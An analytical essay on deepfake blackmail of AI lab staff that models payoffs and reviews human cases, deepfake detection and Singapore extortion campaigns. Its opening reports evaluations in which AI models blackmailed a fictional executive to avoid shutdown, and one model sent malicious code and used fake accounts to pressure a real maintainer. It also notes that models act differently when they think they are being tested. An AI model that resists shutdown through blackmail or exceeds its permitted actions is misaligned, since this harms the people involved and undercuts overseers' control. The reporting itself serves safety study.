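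Many models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original set-up. In an adapted version, o3 blackmailed him in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models hardly ever blackmailed him.

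The researchers had put the secret, the deadline and the threat close together and left the models few other options, so these rates don't predict how models would behave in an ordinary office. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Some models may have treated the scenario as a story that called for blackmail, but there is evidence that this doesn't fully explain the results. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

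In this experiment, the affair was real within the story and the emails revealed it, so the models didn't have to make anything up. The test shows that a model with access to an organisation's correspondence could find a genuine secret and use it for traditional blackmail. The scenarios were not designed to test whether models would invent a secret if they found none.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The institute, which described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the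 conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. When it was asked separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

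People had used the same trick before. Around 2022, several accounts, probably fake, complained to the overworked maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, that he was too slow. He gave a helpful newcomer more control, and in early 2024 a programmer discovered that the newcomer had hidden a back door in the software. The pressure apparently came from invented people who seemed impatient, as in the British test, and no one needed to threaten the maintainer or have damaging information about him.

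### The count

The table covers the five human cases from 2024 to 2026. For cases no court has decided, it gives what prosecutors, officials or investigators allege.

| Case | Did someone single out company staff? | Was there a threat with a demand? | Was there fabricated compromising material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No, an employee took the files | No | No |
| OpenAI | Allegedly, by recording executives | None alleged | None alleged |
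| Palantir | Allegedly | No demand reported, but officials speak of intimidation | None alleged |
| Anthropic impersonation | No, the targets were outside policy experts | None reported | None, only false identities |
| Nvidia | Allegedly | None reported | None reported |

There are three alleged cases of targeting, but none is established as coercion and none involved blackmail with fabricated material. The pressure on Google and Apple in Moscow, before this period, was clearly coercion, but it didn't involve fabricated material either. In the AI tests, one set of models blackmailed a fictional executive with a secret that was true in the story, and one model pressured a real maintainer through fake accounts.

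Five cases are too few to show that blackmail is rare. Even if blackmail played a part in 45% of all such cases, a random sample of five would include none about one time in 20. These five also aren't a random sample. Prosecutors, security companies and journalists found them because someone left a recorder in a television, chased a car or sent a suspicious email. An employee who quietly gives in to a blackmailer leaves much less evidence.

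## What changes when the material can be fabricated?

None of the known cases involves a lab employee blackmailed with a fake, so they can't show how well such blackmail would work. Another approach is to work out what a target would gain by giving in. The engineer in the invented case can do what the sender of the video wants or refuse.

### What the target gains by complying

Suppose for now that she has time to think and cares only about the consequences. Let H be the harm to her if the sender releases the video and people believe it, and let b be the chance that people believe it once it is released. A video that nobody believes still does some harm, so let r be the share of H that remains in that case. If the sender releases the video, her expected harm is [b + (1 − b)r] × H.

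She doesn't know what the sender will do. Let t be the chance of release if she refuses, and s the chance of release if she complies, which isn't zero because blackmailers break promises. Complying also has its own cost, K, which includes betraying her employer, risking prison and facing further demands. On average, refusing costs her t × [b + (1 − b)r] × H, and complying costs her s × [b + (1 − b)r] × H + K. She therefore gains by complying only if

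(t − s) × [b + (1 − b)r] × H > K

The left side is the harm she can expect to avoid by giving in. The table uses invented numbers, with H = 200, K = 40 and t − s = 0.3 (for example, a 50% chance of release if she refuses and 20% if she complies).

| Invented situation | b | r | Harm avoided by complying | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The material is real | 0.95 | 0.2 | 57.6 | Comply |
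| The material is fake | 0.4 | 0.2 | 31.2 | Refuse |
| It is fake and her employer backs her | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.8 | Refuse |
| It is fake and her employer suspends anyone accused | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45.6 | Comply |

The video is as convincing in the last row as in the second. Only r is higher, because the employer suspends the employee, who loses work and standing even if she later clears her name. That increase is enough to make blackmail with a fake succeed when she would otherwise have had good reason to resist.

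With these values of H, K and t − s, she gains by complying whenever the part in square brackets is more than two thirds. If r is 0.2, this requires people to be more than 58% likely to believe the video. If r is above two thirds, she gains by complying even when nobody believes the video, and proving it false doesn't help her.

The third row is somewhat optimistic, because an employer can decide for itself whether to believe the video but can't control whether her husband does. Suppose 120 of the 200 units of harm would come from family and friends and 80 from work, and the employer's support lowers b to 0.1 only at work. The harm she avoids by complying is then about 25 units instead of 16.8. Refusing is still better, but by a smaller margin.

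### What the blackmailer's word is worth

Blackmail combines a threat to release the material with a promise not to. *Credible Commitments*, which discusses bargaining between states, points out that a threat becomes a burden to whoever made it when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. If the engineer refuses, the sender has to release the material or back down. If she complies, the sender has to give up leverage that would still work on her.

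A blackmailer may not find it worthwhile to carry out a threat. In his 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats are inherently somewhat implausible because carrying them out is costly or irrational. *Extortion and trade negotiations* counts a threat as a true one only if the extorter would be worse off carrying it out than dropping it. Someone who releases the video loses their hold over the engineer and may leave traces for the police, which makes t smaller. But a blackmailer with other targets might release it anyway to frighten the others.

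Ransomware offers some evidence on both points. In these attacks, criminals lock an organisation's files and often claim to have copied them too. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) analysed 452 attacks that victims had reported to the Dutch police or an incident-response company. In about half of them, the researchers couldn't tell whether the criminals had taken any data. Their game-theoretic model suggests that criminals will tend to claim to have stolen data whether or not they did.

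In two of the six negotiations that Meurs and colleagues describe in detail, the victims doubted the claim and refused to pay, and the criminals published nothing. A third victim looked at a list of the stolen files, decided they weren't important and also refused, but that victim's data appeared online. A gang called Maze told victims who paid that it had deleted their data, but gave them no conclusive proof.

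Bluff extortion creates the same uncertainty for an individual. Someone with a real secret who thinks there is only an even chance that the sender has any material should halve the 57.6 in the table to 28.8, and would then do better to refuse. The engineer knows that the video is false, so her uncertainty is instead about what other people will think.

A promise to delete a fake is also worth less than a promise to delete a real photograph, because anyone with the right software can make another fake, whereas destroying every copy of a real photograph ends the threat. This should bring s closer to t. If the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 in the invented example, complying spares her at most 40 units of harm, even if everyone is certain to believe the video. Complying itself does her at least that much harm, so giving in would not be worthwhile however convincing the fake was.

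### More targets or weaker threats?

The best-known argument that fakes widen the pool of targets comes from the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they predicted that blackmailers would be able to threaten people who would normally have "little or nothing to fear". Such people might doubt that they could disprove a fake, or fear that a correction would come too late or reach too few people. Chesney and Citron thought victims might hand over money, business secrets or real nude pictures. Their earlier Lawfare essay also mentions confidential information.

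The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) warns that fakes could be used to blackmail people with access to classified information, but it cites no example. It does report that foreign intelligence operatives had used generated photos on fake social media accounts to try to recruit sources, which is deception rather than blackmail. Ordinary criminals have already begun using fakes for blackmail. According to ESET's *How to combat deepfakes and sextortion*, the FBI warned in 2023 that people were altering pictures of adults and minors into sexual images, partly for extortion.

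Sceptics argue that fakes will become so common that they lose their force. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at Britain's Conflict Studies Research Centre, argued that people had heard so much about deepfakes that nobody would be fooled, and that deepfakes "no longer have the power to shock". Tim Hwang expected detection software to improve as fakes multiplied and the large platforms to remove them. *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, summarises both arguments and rejects them. Neither argument is specifically about blackmail, but if Giles is right, threatening to release a fake should achieve little.

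Some of the early scepticism reflected the poor quality of the fakes. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) called concerns about fake videos of politicians a "damp squib" and described videos of the Russian and Ukrainian presidents as too crude to be serious attempts at misinformation. This reason for doubt has weakened as the software has improved. Giles's argument doesn't depend on quality, because it is about what people have learned to expect.

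Fakes did make real material less useful in at least one case. During the 2017 French presidential election, hackers whom Chesney and Citron identify as Russian stole many documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some of them and published the collection. Macron's team had planted false documents in its own systems, so outsiders had reason to distrust anything leaked from them. Chesney and Citron count this among several reasons the operation failed, which also include dull material, bad timing and clumsy work by the hackers.

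But Giles's argument protects the engineer only if her husband, her manager and the journalist doubt this particular video. Scepticism among the general public isn't enough. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) looked at reactions to a generated recording of Sudan's army chief and found that only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. People mostly judged the recording by its source and by their own politics. A husband who already suspects an affair may likewise believe the video, even if he has read a lot about deepfakes.

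Hwang's reasons help the engineer even less. Her husband probably won't run detection software, and a platform can't remove a video that the sender emails to three people. Chesney and Citron made a similar point about fakes that circulate only narrowly. Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Lawfare interviewed about his paper *Pyrite or Panic?*, is also sceptical of the alarm over deepfakes. But he looks to institutions rather than technology for protection, and the institution that matters most for the engineer is the lab.

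The sceptics' argument also depends on r being low. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, cites research suggesting that a fake can do lasting damage to a public figure's reputation without being credible, as long as enough people see it. Scientific American argues that the damage is done by the time anyone disproves a fake. Both points apply more to politicians than to an engineer whose video goes to three people, one of whom she can call that evening.

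Chesney and Citron's prediction holds only if people without secrets expect enough harm from a fake to make complying worthwhile and believe that complying will prevent it. Even then, a larger pool of possible targets doesn't necessarily mean that more people will give in. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 1,000 employees have a secret that a blackmailer could discover, and that half of them, or ten people, would comply if threatened. If fakes let the blackmailer threaten all 1,000 and 2% would comply, the number rises to 20. It falls below ten only if fewer than 1% would comply.

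These numbers are also invented, but they show that both sides could be right. Fakes could make each threat much weaker and still increase the number of employees a blackmailer could coerce. Which effect is larger depends on how often people give in, and the next section covers the evidence on that.

### The liar's dividend

Greater scepticism about recordings would protect the guilty as well as the innocent. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains because others are ready to dismiss real evidence as fake. They argue that this advantage grows as the public learns more about deepfakes.

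The same scepticism would make traditional blackmail less effective. If the chance that people believe a real recording falls from 0.95 to 0.5 in the invented example, the harm avoided by complying falls from 57.6 to 36. Even a target with a true secret would then do better to refuse and call the recording a fake. But a lab trying to catch an employee who really is selling its secrets would also be told that its evidence is fake.

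Researchers have tested whether such denials help politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) found that false claims of misinformation increased support for politicians when people had read about a scandal, but were largely ineffective against video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that the tactic could also work against video. The study's 182 participants watched a genuine clip of a politician slurring their words, and rated the politician as a better leader after a false claim that the clip was a deepfake than after an apology. Part of the difference may be because an apology is also an admission, but the false claim did make participants more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

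A denial can be useful even if it convinces nobody in the end. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this argument about trials at the International Criminal Court, where a commander might claim that someone had cloned his voice. An employee who has leaked secrets could similarly gain time by calling the evidence a forgery. A lab therefore can't promise to treat every accusation as fake, but it can lower r by promising not to punish anyone until it has investigated.

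### Harder cases

The engineer can't deny everything, because she does know the man in the video and she did attend the conferences. If the people who receive the video check those details first and find them correct, they may trust the rest. Suppose this raises b from 0.4 to 0.6. The harm she avoids by complying then rises from 31.2 to 40.8, which is just enough to make complying the better choice. The problem would be worse with documents. Chesney and Citron describe a scenario from a report by Harvard's Belfer Center in which an adversary releases stolen documents together with forgeries, then "leaks" fake video or audio that appears to confirm the forgeries.

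A target may also have a real secret unrelated to the fake. For example, an employee with an undisclosed second job might worry that an investigation of the video would uncover it. If refusing brings a 10% chance of exposing a secret that would do him 100 units of harm, it adds 10 units to the expected harm of refusing. A fake that scored 31.2 now scores 41.2, and complying becomes the better choice for him. He might also refuse without telling anyone, which keeps his secret safe but leaves the lab unaware of the threat. He would have less to fear if the lab investigated only the threat.

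False proof of a leak is even harder for the lab to deal with, because the lab itself has to be convinced that the proof is false. It can't lower b to 0.1 just by announcing that it trusts its staff, since a real leaker would benefit from the same announcement. A leaker might even have forged the proof. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* relays sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's warning that a wrongdoer could fabricate evidence to frame someone else.

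The stakes are also higher, since the employee could lose her career or go to prison. If H is 300 instead of 200, a forgery with b = 0.4 and r = 0.2 scores 46.8, so she complies even though her employer hasn't suspended her. If the employer also made sure that an employee it cleared suffered no lasting harm (r = 0), the score would be 36 and she would refuse. K, which weighs against complying, should also be high, because the blackmailer is asking her to commit a real breach to hide an invented one.

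Timing can make a disproved accusation almost as harmful as a believed one. Chesney and Citron imagine someone releasing a fake video of a young athlete just as professional teams are choosing new players. Cautious teams pass him over, and it doesn't help him much if they later conclude that the video was fake. Similarly, if a lab suspended a tester a few days before deciding whether to release a model, she could be cleared within a week and still miss the decision.

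### Why one report can protect many people

When material is easy to fabricate, a blackmailer can threaten many employees, but each threat gives the lab another chance to find out. If n people receive threats and each reports independently with probability p, the chance that the lab hears from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten people, that chance is 65% if p = 0.1 and 99.9% if p = 0.5.

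For a single target, the chance is p. A careful blackmailer could therefore go unnoticed by threatening one well-chosen person, but probably not by threatening dozens. This limits how much a blackmailer can gain from the wider pool of targets.

Assuming that people decide independently whether to report is a strong assumption, because colleagues often have the same reasons for silence. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole team distrusts the security department and nobody reports, and that otherwise each person reports with probability 0.2. Each person's overall probability of reporting is still 0.1, but the lab's chance of hearing about the threats falls from 65% to 45%.

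A report from one target may also come too late if another has already given in. If each of ten targets has a 5% chance of complying, there is a 40% chance that at least one does, and one may be enough for an attacker to get model weights. Early reports are the most useful because the lab can then warn everyone else that fakes are being sent. Anyone who receives a fake after that will know that the lab is likely to believe them, which moves them from the second row of the table towards the third.

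The lab has another reason to want blackmail attempts reported, one that the targeted engineer doesn't share. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares a single target facing many possible extorters to a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. A lab is in that position, and a reputation for standing by its staff could discourage future attempts. The engineer probably expects to be blackmailed only once, so she bears the risk of refusing while others get most of the benefit of deterrence. That is a good argument for the lab to take on as much of her risk as it can.

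### Panic and shame

The inequality assumes that the target can estimate these numbers and compare them calmly. Ellsberg argued that successful blackmail is an art rather than a matter of logic, because people judge payoffs and risks subjectively. The engineer acts on her own estimate of b, which may be wrong. If fear makes her put it at 0.9 when it is really 0.4, complying appears to save her 55.2 units of harm instead of 31.2, and she gives in. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, warns that scammers use deepfakes to create urgency or fear that "short-circuits critical thinking".

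Shame doesn't fit the calculation well either, because it begins when she opens the message, before anyone else has seen the video. To get help, she may have to show it to a stranger in the security team. The inequality leaves out the embarrassment of reporting, which could lead her to refuse without telling anyone, or to comply. Being innocent may make it easier for her to ask for help, but it gives her limited protection against humiliation.

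The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub experienced this after a fake sex video of her spread in April 2018. According to Stanford CIS, she received death and rape threats, could hardly eat or speak for weeks, and stopped writing for months. This was public harassment rather than blackmail, and many viewers may have believed the video. Still, her reaction suggests that H can be very large for someone who knows the material is false.

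Panic matters most at the first demand, because complying once gives the sender evidence of a real breach. If exposing that breach would harm the engineer as much as the real material in the table, the second demand scores 57.6, and she would judge complying the better choice even when calm.

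## Are fakes believed, and do their targets give in?

People are only slightly better than chance at recognising fake pictures and videos, but very few known targets of mass blackmail with fakes have paid. Whether the engineer gives in depends partly on how likely others are to believe the video, and researchers have measured how well people judge clips of strangers. How often targets give in is much less certain, because nearly all the evidence comes from cases in which criminals wanted money.

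### Can people tell?

Diel and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis, *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, participants correctly told real from fake 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best with audio (62%), followed by video (57%), images (53%) and text (52%), but the margin of error around each average included 50%. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still images with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% accuracy.

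Such averages include fakes from older software. The table shows three recent experiments that report results for real and fake material separately.

| Experiment | Material | Participants | Right about fakes | Right about real material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26* | Silent five-second videos | About 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) | Videos | 195 | 72% | 79% |
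| Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | English speech | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

The results vary because the fakes differ. Shykula and colleagues used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The same participants caught 70% to 75% of the fakes in two other collections, which consist largely of swapped or animated faces. But Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on face images from five generators and found that images from the more recent generators were not necessarily harder to spot.

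For a blackmail target, the most worrying result is that participants in the *DF26* study caught only 25% of the fake videos that one generator made from real photographs. They also called 24% of the real videos fake, so they evidently couldn't tell the two apart. However, the clips showed people talking to a camera or an interviewer, and a longer video of two people in a hotel room might contain more mistakes.

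Watching the video should therefore hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose the engineer's husband starts out thinking it is equally likely to be real or fake, and judges videos as well as these participants did. If it looks real to him, the chance that it is real rises from 50% to just 62%. If the video comes from the most deceptive generator, the chance stays at about 50% whether it looks real or fake to him. What he already believes about his wife and the man from the conferences matters much more.

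He may not reason that way, because people are too confident in their judgment of what they see. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, found that participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were just as confident about fake videos as about real ones, although they made more mistakes with the fakes.

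*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an experiment with voice clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners took the clone and the original for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A cloned voice can thus convince a colleague that the engineer is speaking even if something about the recording sounds odd.

Participants in these experiments know that some of the clips are fake, which probably makes them more suspicious than a husband who opens an unexpected email. But they don't know the people in the clips. A husband knows his wife's voice, body and habits, and may notice that a scar is missing.

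Training helps people spot fakes a little. In the study by Hashmi and colleagues, telling participants which answers were wrong raised their accuracy from 63.3% to 68.0%. Guo and colleagues taught people what to look for in fake faces, and accuracy had not fallen significantly when 342 of them were retested five months later. A lab could train its security team this way, but not everyone a blackmailer might send a video to.

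People also seem to have become more suspicious of real recordings. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar listening game from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech had barely changed, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Part of the fall may be due to the two studies using different recordings. If it reflects growing distrust, that distrust protects innocent targets but also increases the liar's dividend, making it easier to dismiss real recordings as fake.

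Someone who doubts a fake may still react to it. *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) reviewed 24 experiments with 20,685 participants and found that deepfakes heightened viewers' emotions. A manager who accepts that a video of an engineer is fake may still feel awkward when the two next meet.

### Can software tell?

Detection software does very well on the kind of fake it was trained on. In *Is this real?*, a detector was highly accurate on still images of faces, though people could barely tell the real ones from the fakes. Müller and Choong tested a detector alongside human listeners, and it classified speech correctly 94.5% of the time. Accuracy usually drops when the fakes come from sources the detector wasn't trained on.

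*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The best commercial detection tools correctly classified 89% of the audio, 82% of the images and 78% of the videos. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would get at least 90% right, but they inferred this from how often their own labellers agreed with each other and did not test it.

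*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial detection tools on political images and videos from social media. The best tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly, but none classified more than 77.3% of the videos correctly. Most of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three video tools.

Academic detectors did even worse on the newest videos. Shykula and colleagues tested nine, all trained on older face manipulations, and scored them by how often they rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. Guessing would score 50%, and the best detector scored 69.7%. After the researchers retrained that detector on videos from a different, newer generator, it scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on two other generators helped little or not at all, so a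 lab can't assume that an update will fix the problem.

The one contrary result comes from *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), in which people outperformed every detector. When they called a video fake, they were right about 99% of the time, but they missed about 29% of the fakes.

None of these tests used the kind of material the engineer received. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 papers on detecting deepfakes. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 71% dealt with videos of public figures and only one paper dealt mainly with intimate images of private people. This is understandable, since researchers can't freely share such images, but it means nobody can give the engineer a reliable error rate for her video.

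A lab should therefore treat a detector's finding that the video is fake as useful support for the engineer, but it shouldn't hold a finding of no manipulation against her. Such a finding means little, because the best commercial video tool in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* missed almost a quarter of the fakes.

### What records can prove

Another approach is to record a file's origin when someone creates it. The best-known system, Content Credentials, attaches a signed history to a picture, video or recording. The signature becomes invalid if anyone alters the history, so a valid one shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since.

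A content credential does not show that the content is true, as the American National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts point out in NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025). They also warn against distrusting media just because it has no credentials, since using them is generally voluntary and people may have good reasons not to. A blackmailer's video will probably arrive without credentials, as would most genuine videos.

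The NSA suggests that people who consistently sign their own media make it harder for others to pass off a fake as theirs. That could protect an executive who publishes speeches, but it wouldn't help the engineer against a video supposedly filmed in secret, because nobody would expect the engineer to have signed it.

Hidden watermarks, which software can read but people can't see, could help her more. Some AI generators add them to everything they produce. A valid watermark would be strong evidence that the video came from a generator, though the absence of one would prove nothing. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that signed histories and watermarks work best together. They also warn that attackers can make real content look synthetic and synthetic content look real, and that an offline camera can't provide a trustworthy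 history without secure hardware. Microsoft helped found the coalition behind Content Credentials, so it has little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

Ordinary records may clear a person sooner than any analysis of the video. Phone locations, building passes and travel bookings can show that the engineer was in another city on the night in question. But this only works if the video can be tied to a particular place and time, and in her case the records would also confirm that she and the man attended the same conferences.

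### Files planted on activists' computers

The best-documented case of planted files comes from India. In 2018, police in Pune began arresting activists, lawyers and academics after violence at the village of Bhima Koregaon. The police accused them of links to a banned Maoist party, and accused some of them of discussing a plot to kill the prime minister. Much of the evidence consisted of letters that investigators found on the defendants' computers, including the laptop of Rona Wilson, a campaigner for prisoners' rights.

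Wilson's lawyers gave a copy of the laptop's drive to Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics company. Arsenal reported in February 2021 that an attacker had controlled the laptop for about 22 months and had placed ten incriminating letters in a hidden folder. It found that some of the letters were written in a newer version of Microsoft Word than Wilson had, and it found no sign that anyone had ever opened them on the laptop. It later identified 22 more planted files. Three outside experts who reviewed the first report for the *Washington Post* considered its conclusions valid.

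India's National Investigation Agency rejected the findings and said a government laboratory had found no malware. Wilson stayed in jail until January 2025, when a court granted him bail because he had been held so long without trial. He had spent six and a half years in custody, almost four of them after Arsenal's first report. Another defendant, the Jesuit priest Stan Swamy, died in custody in July 2021 at 84. Arsenal reported in December 2022 that an attacker had planted files on Swamy's computer as well.

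Nobody is known to have blackmailed these people, and a company has far less power over its staff than a state has over prisoners. Still, the case suggests that an employee would have reason to be afraid if there were forged proof of a leak on her laptop. Experts needed a full copy of the drive and a lot of time to show how the letters had got there, and their findings did not free anyone quickly. A lab could investigate a work laptop faster because it controls the logs, but it could examine a private phone only if the employee agreed to hand it over.

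### Proof is slower than publication

In January 2024, a recording in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks spread overnight. The principal received threats, and the school district removed him from the school while it investigated. Police determined with the help of outside specialists that the recording was fake, and announced this in April, more than three months after it spread. They arrested the school's athletic director, whom the principal had been investigating over the use of school money. The athletic director accepted a conviction in 2025 without admitting guilt.

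The principal denied everything from the start, but his employer had no quick way to clear him. A lab that received a similar recording of a safety tester could face the same delay.

Large platforms may not remove fakes fast enough either. Also in January 2024, a single post with fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift stayed on X for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. The engineer could deny that the video was real the same evening, but she might need weeks to convince a sceptical husband that it was fake.

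### Do people believe a denial?

Five survey experiments by Schiff and colleagues, with more than 15,000 American adults, give some idea of how well a denial works without proof. Participants read or watched a report of a real political scandal. The researchers then showed most of them an invented response from the politician, chosen at random. In some versions, the politician called the story misinformation and stressed how hard it is to know what to believe. In others, the politician used the misinformation claim to rally supporters against the opposing side. The researchers compared these two responses with an apology and with silence.

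The false claims helped against written reports but did little against video. Among people who had read about the scandal, both versions worked on supporters and opponents, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media.

Schiff and colleagues studied guilty politicians, but people who hear a denial often can't tell whether the speaker is guilty. If false denials work poorly against video, true ones may too, and the engineer would find it harder to deny a fake video than forged messages. This difference may be shrinking, because Schiff's experiments predate today's video generators, and Grohmann and colleagues more recently found that a false denial could work against video.

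### The Singapore campaigns

The best evidence on whether targets of fakes give in comes from Singapore, where two blackmail campaigns in 2024 targeted people through their jobs. In March and April, victims received letters at work with their faces pasted onto an obscene photograph of a man and a woman. The letters threatened consequences unless the victim wrote to an email address. Those who did then received a demand for money, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Mails* (2024).

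Police had received more than 70 reports by 19 April and more than 170 by 1 May. They knew of only one victim who had lost money, a 50-year-old who replied and transferred S$20,000 (about US$15,000). After a two-week operation, police were investigating 12 people aged 18 to 46 on suspicion of supplying bank accounts and SIM cards to the blackmailers. They had also recovered at least S$115,000 in suspected criminal proceeds, some of it apparently from other scams. The Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024) describes the 12 as helping syndicates abroad, so the people who wrote the letters may never have been in Singapore.

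The second campaign began on 26 November and targeted the government. More than 100 recipients in over 30 agencies reported emails that threatened to publish a compromising video unless they paid 50,000 USDT, a digital currency, worth about US$50,000. Each email contained what looked like a screenshot from the video. The images were identical except for the face, which the senders had apparently taken from public sources such as LinkedIn.

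Chiu and Lim (2024) reported in *In Singapore, political office-holders, gov't agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* that the targets included five Cabinet ministers and seven other political office-holders, all of them men, as well as staff at public hospitals. Police issued a public warning on 27 November. A day later, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the emails in detail and named the office-holders in *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024). It told staff to go to the police and advised the public to ignore payment instructions. Nobody had reported losing any money.

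Naming the ministers took away most of the blackmailers' leverage within two days, because anyone who received the picture afterwards would already know that a dozen other men had been shown in the same pose. Few targets can count on such support, and the blackmailers made the fakes easier to expose by reusing one image.

Similar emails reached members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council on 23 November. South Korean police investigated another wave that month, in which male local councillors in several cities received sexual images with their faces added and a demand for cryptocurrency. The blackmailers seem to have picked officials who had a public photograph and an email address, with little regard for which government they worked for.

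One known payment among more than 170 reports is about 0.6%, and the November campaign had none among more than 100. These figures probably understate how often people paid, because someone who pays to keep a picture secret is unlikely to tell the police. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in November that "some" victims of the earlier scams had transferred money, which suggests more than one. Even if the November recipients were a random sample with perfect reporting, a true rate of up to 3% could produce no payments among 100 people. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 employees, fakes increased the number of people a blackmailer could coerce if more than 1% gave in, and the Singapore figures can't show whether the true rate is above 1%.

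### When the blackmailer talks to the target

Targets seem more likely to pay when the blackmailer deals with them individually. Cabael (2024) interviewed young men in Singapore for *Scammers using deep fake nude images to demand money from victims*, and three of them tell their stories in detail under changed names.

John, 21, met a woman on a dating app and agreed to a video call. Hours later she sent him and a friend of his a picture of John's face on a naked body and demanded S$1,000. He had never sent anyone such a picture, and he ignored her. His friend Sam received a demand for S$2,000 from the same account after a similar call. Sam feared that nobody would believe him, and he paid.

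Joel, 25, had applied for a scholarship and clicked on what he thought was a reply. The website it opened scanned his face, and a few days later he received a realistic explicit video of himself. The blackmailers claimed to have contact details for his relatives, friends and colleagues, and asked for S$700. He paid and begged them to delete the video, but they kept asking for money until he had sent S$2,200. He stopped paying when he told his brother, who suggested going to the police.

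Two of the three people paid, but we can't infer from this how often targets pay in general, because journalists look for people with a story to tell. The cases do show that innocent people sometimes pay. Sam paid because he doubted that others would believe him, and he may have been right. Joel's experience also fits the expectation that a promise to delete a fake is unreliable.

### Bluffs and sextortion

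Blackmailers who have no material can still make money if they send enough emails. *Spams Meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston et al., 2019) examines 4.3 million emails that threatened to expose the recipient's sexual behaviour and demanded bitcoin. The sender typically claimed to have filmed the recipient through a webcam, and sometimes quoted an old password from a data breach to sound credible.

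The researchers traced payments to the bitcoin addresses in the emails and estimated that the senders had collected at least $1.3 million in 11 months, or about 30 cents per email. If each victim paid $500, there were about 2,600 payments, or one for every 1,700 emails. The true payment rate per email was probably lower, because the addresses also received money from people who got emails that weren't in the collection. But filters stopped many of the emails before anyone saw them, so the rate among people who read one may have been considerably higher.

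The Singapore rate of 0.6% is about ten times the estimate for bluffs, but the two aren't comparable because one is based on police reports and the other on emails. The gap therefore doesn't show that a fake picture makes a threat ten times as effective.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received almost 55,000 complaints about sextortion in 2024, 59% more than the year before. Reported losses were about $33.5 million, or roughly $600 per complaint. The figures do not separate people who paid from people who refused, so they do not show how often sextortion works. They also do not separate fakes from real images.

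### The diplomat in Moscow

The closest precedent for a state using a fake against one person's reputation is the video of an American diplomat that appeared on a Russian website in August 2009. He worked at the embassy in Moscow, where his job included contact with religious and human rights groups. The video seemed to show him calling prostitutes and having sex with one in a hotel room.

American officials concluded that someone had made the video by combining genuine footage of a diplomat with footage of another man. The ambassador, John Beyrle, said publicly that the diplomat had done nothing wrong and would stay in his post. The State Department condemned the video as a smear. American officials suspected Russian intelligence, but nobody has proved who made it.

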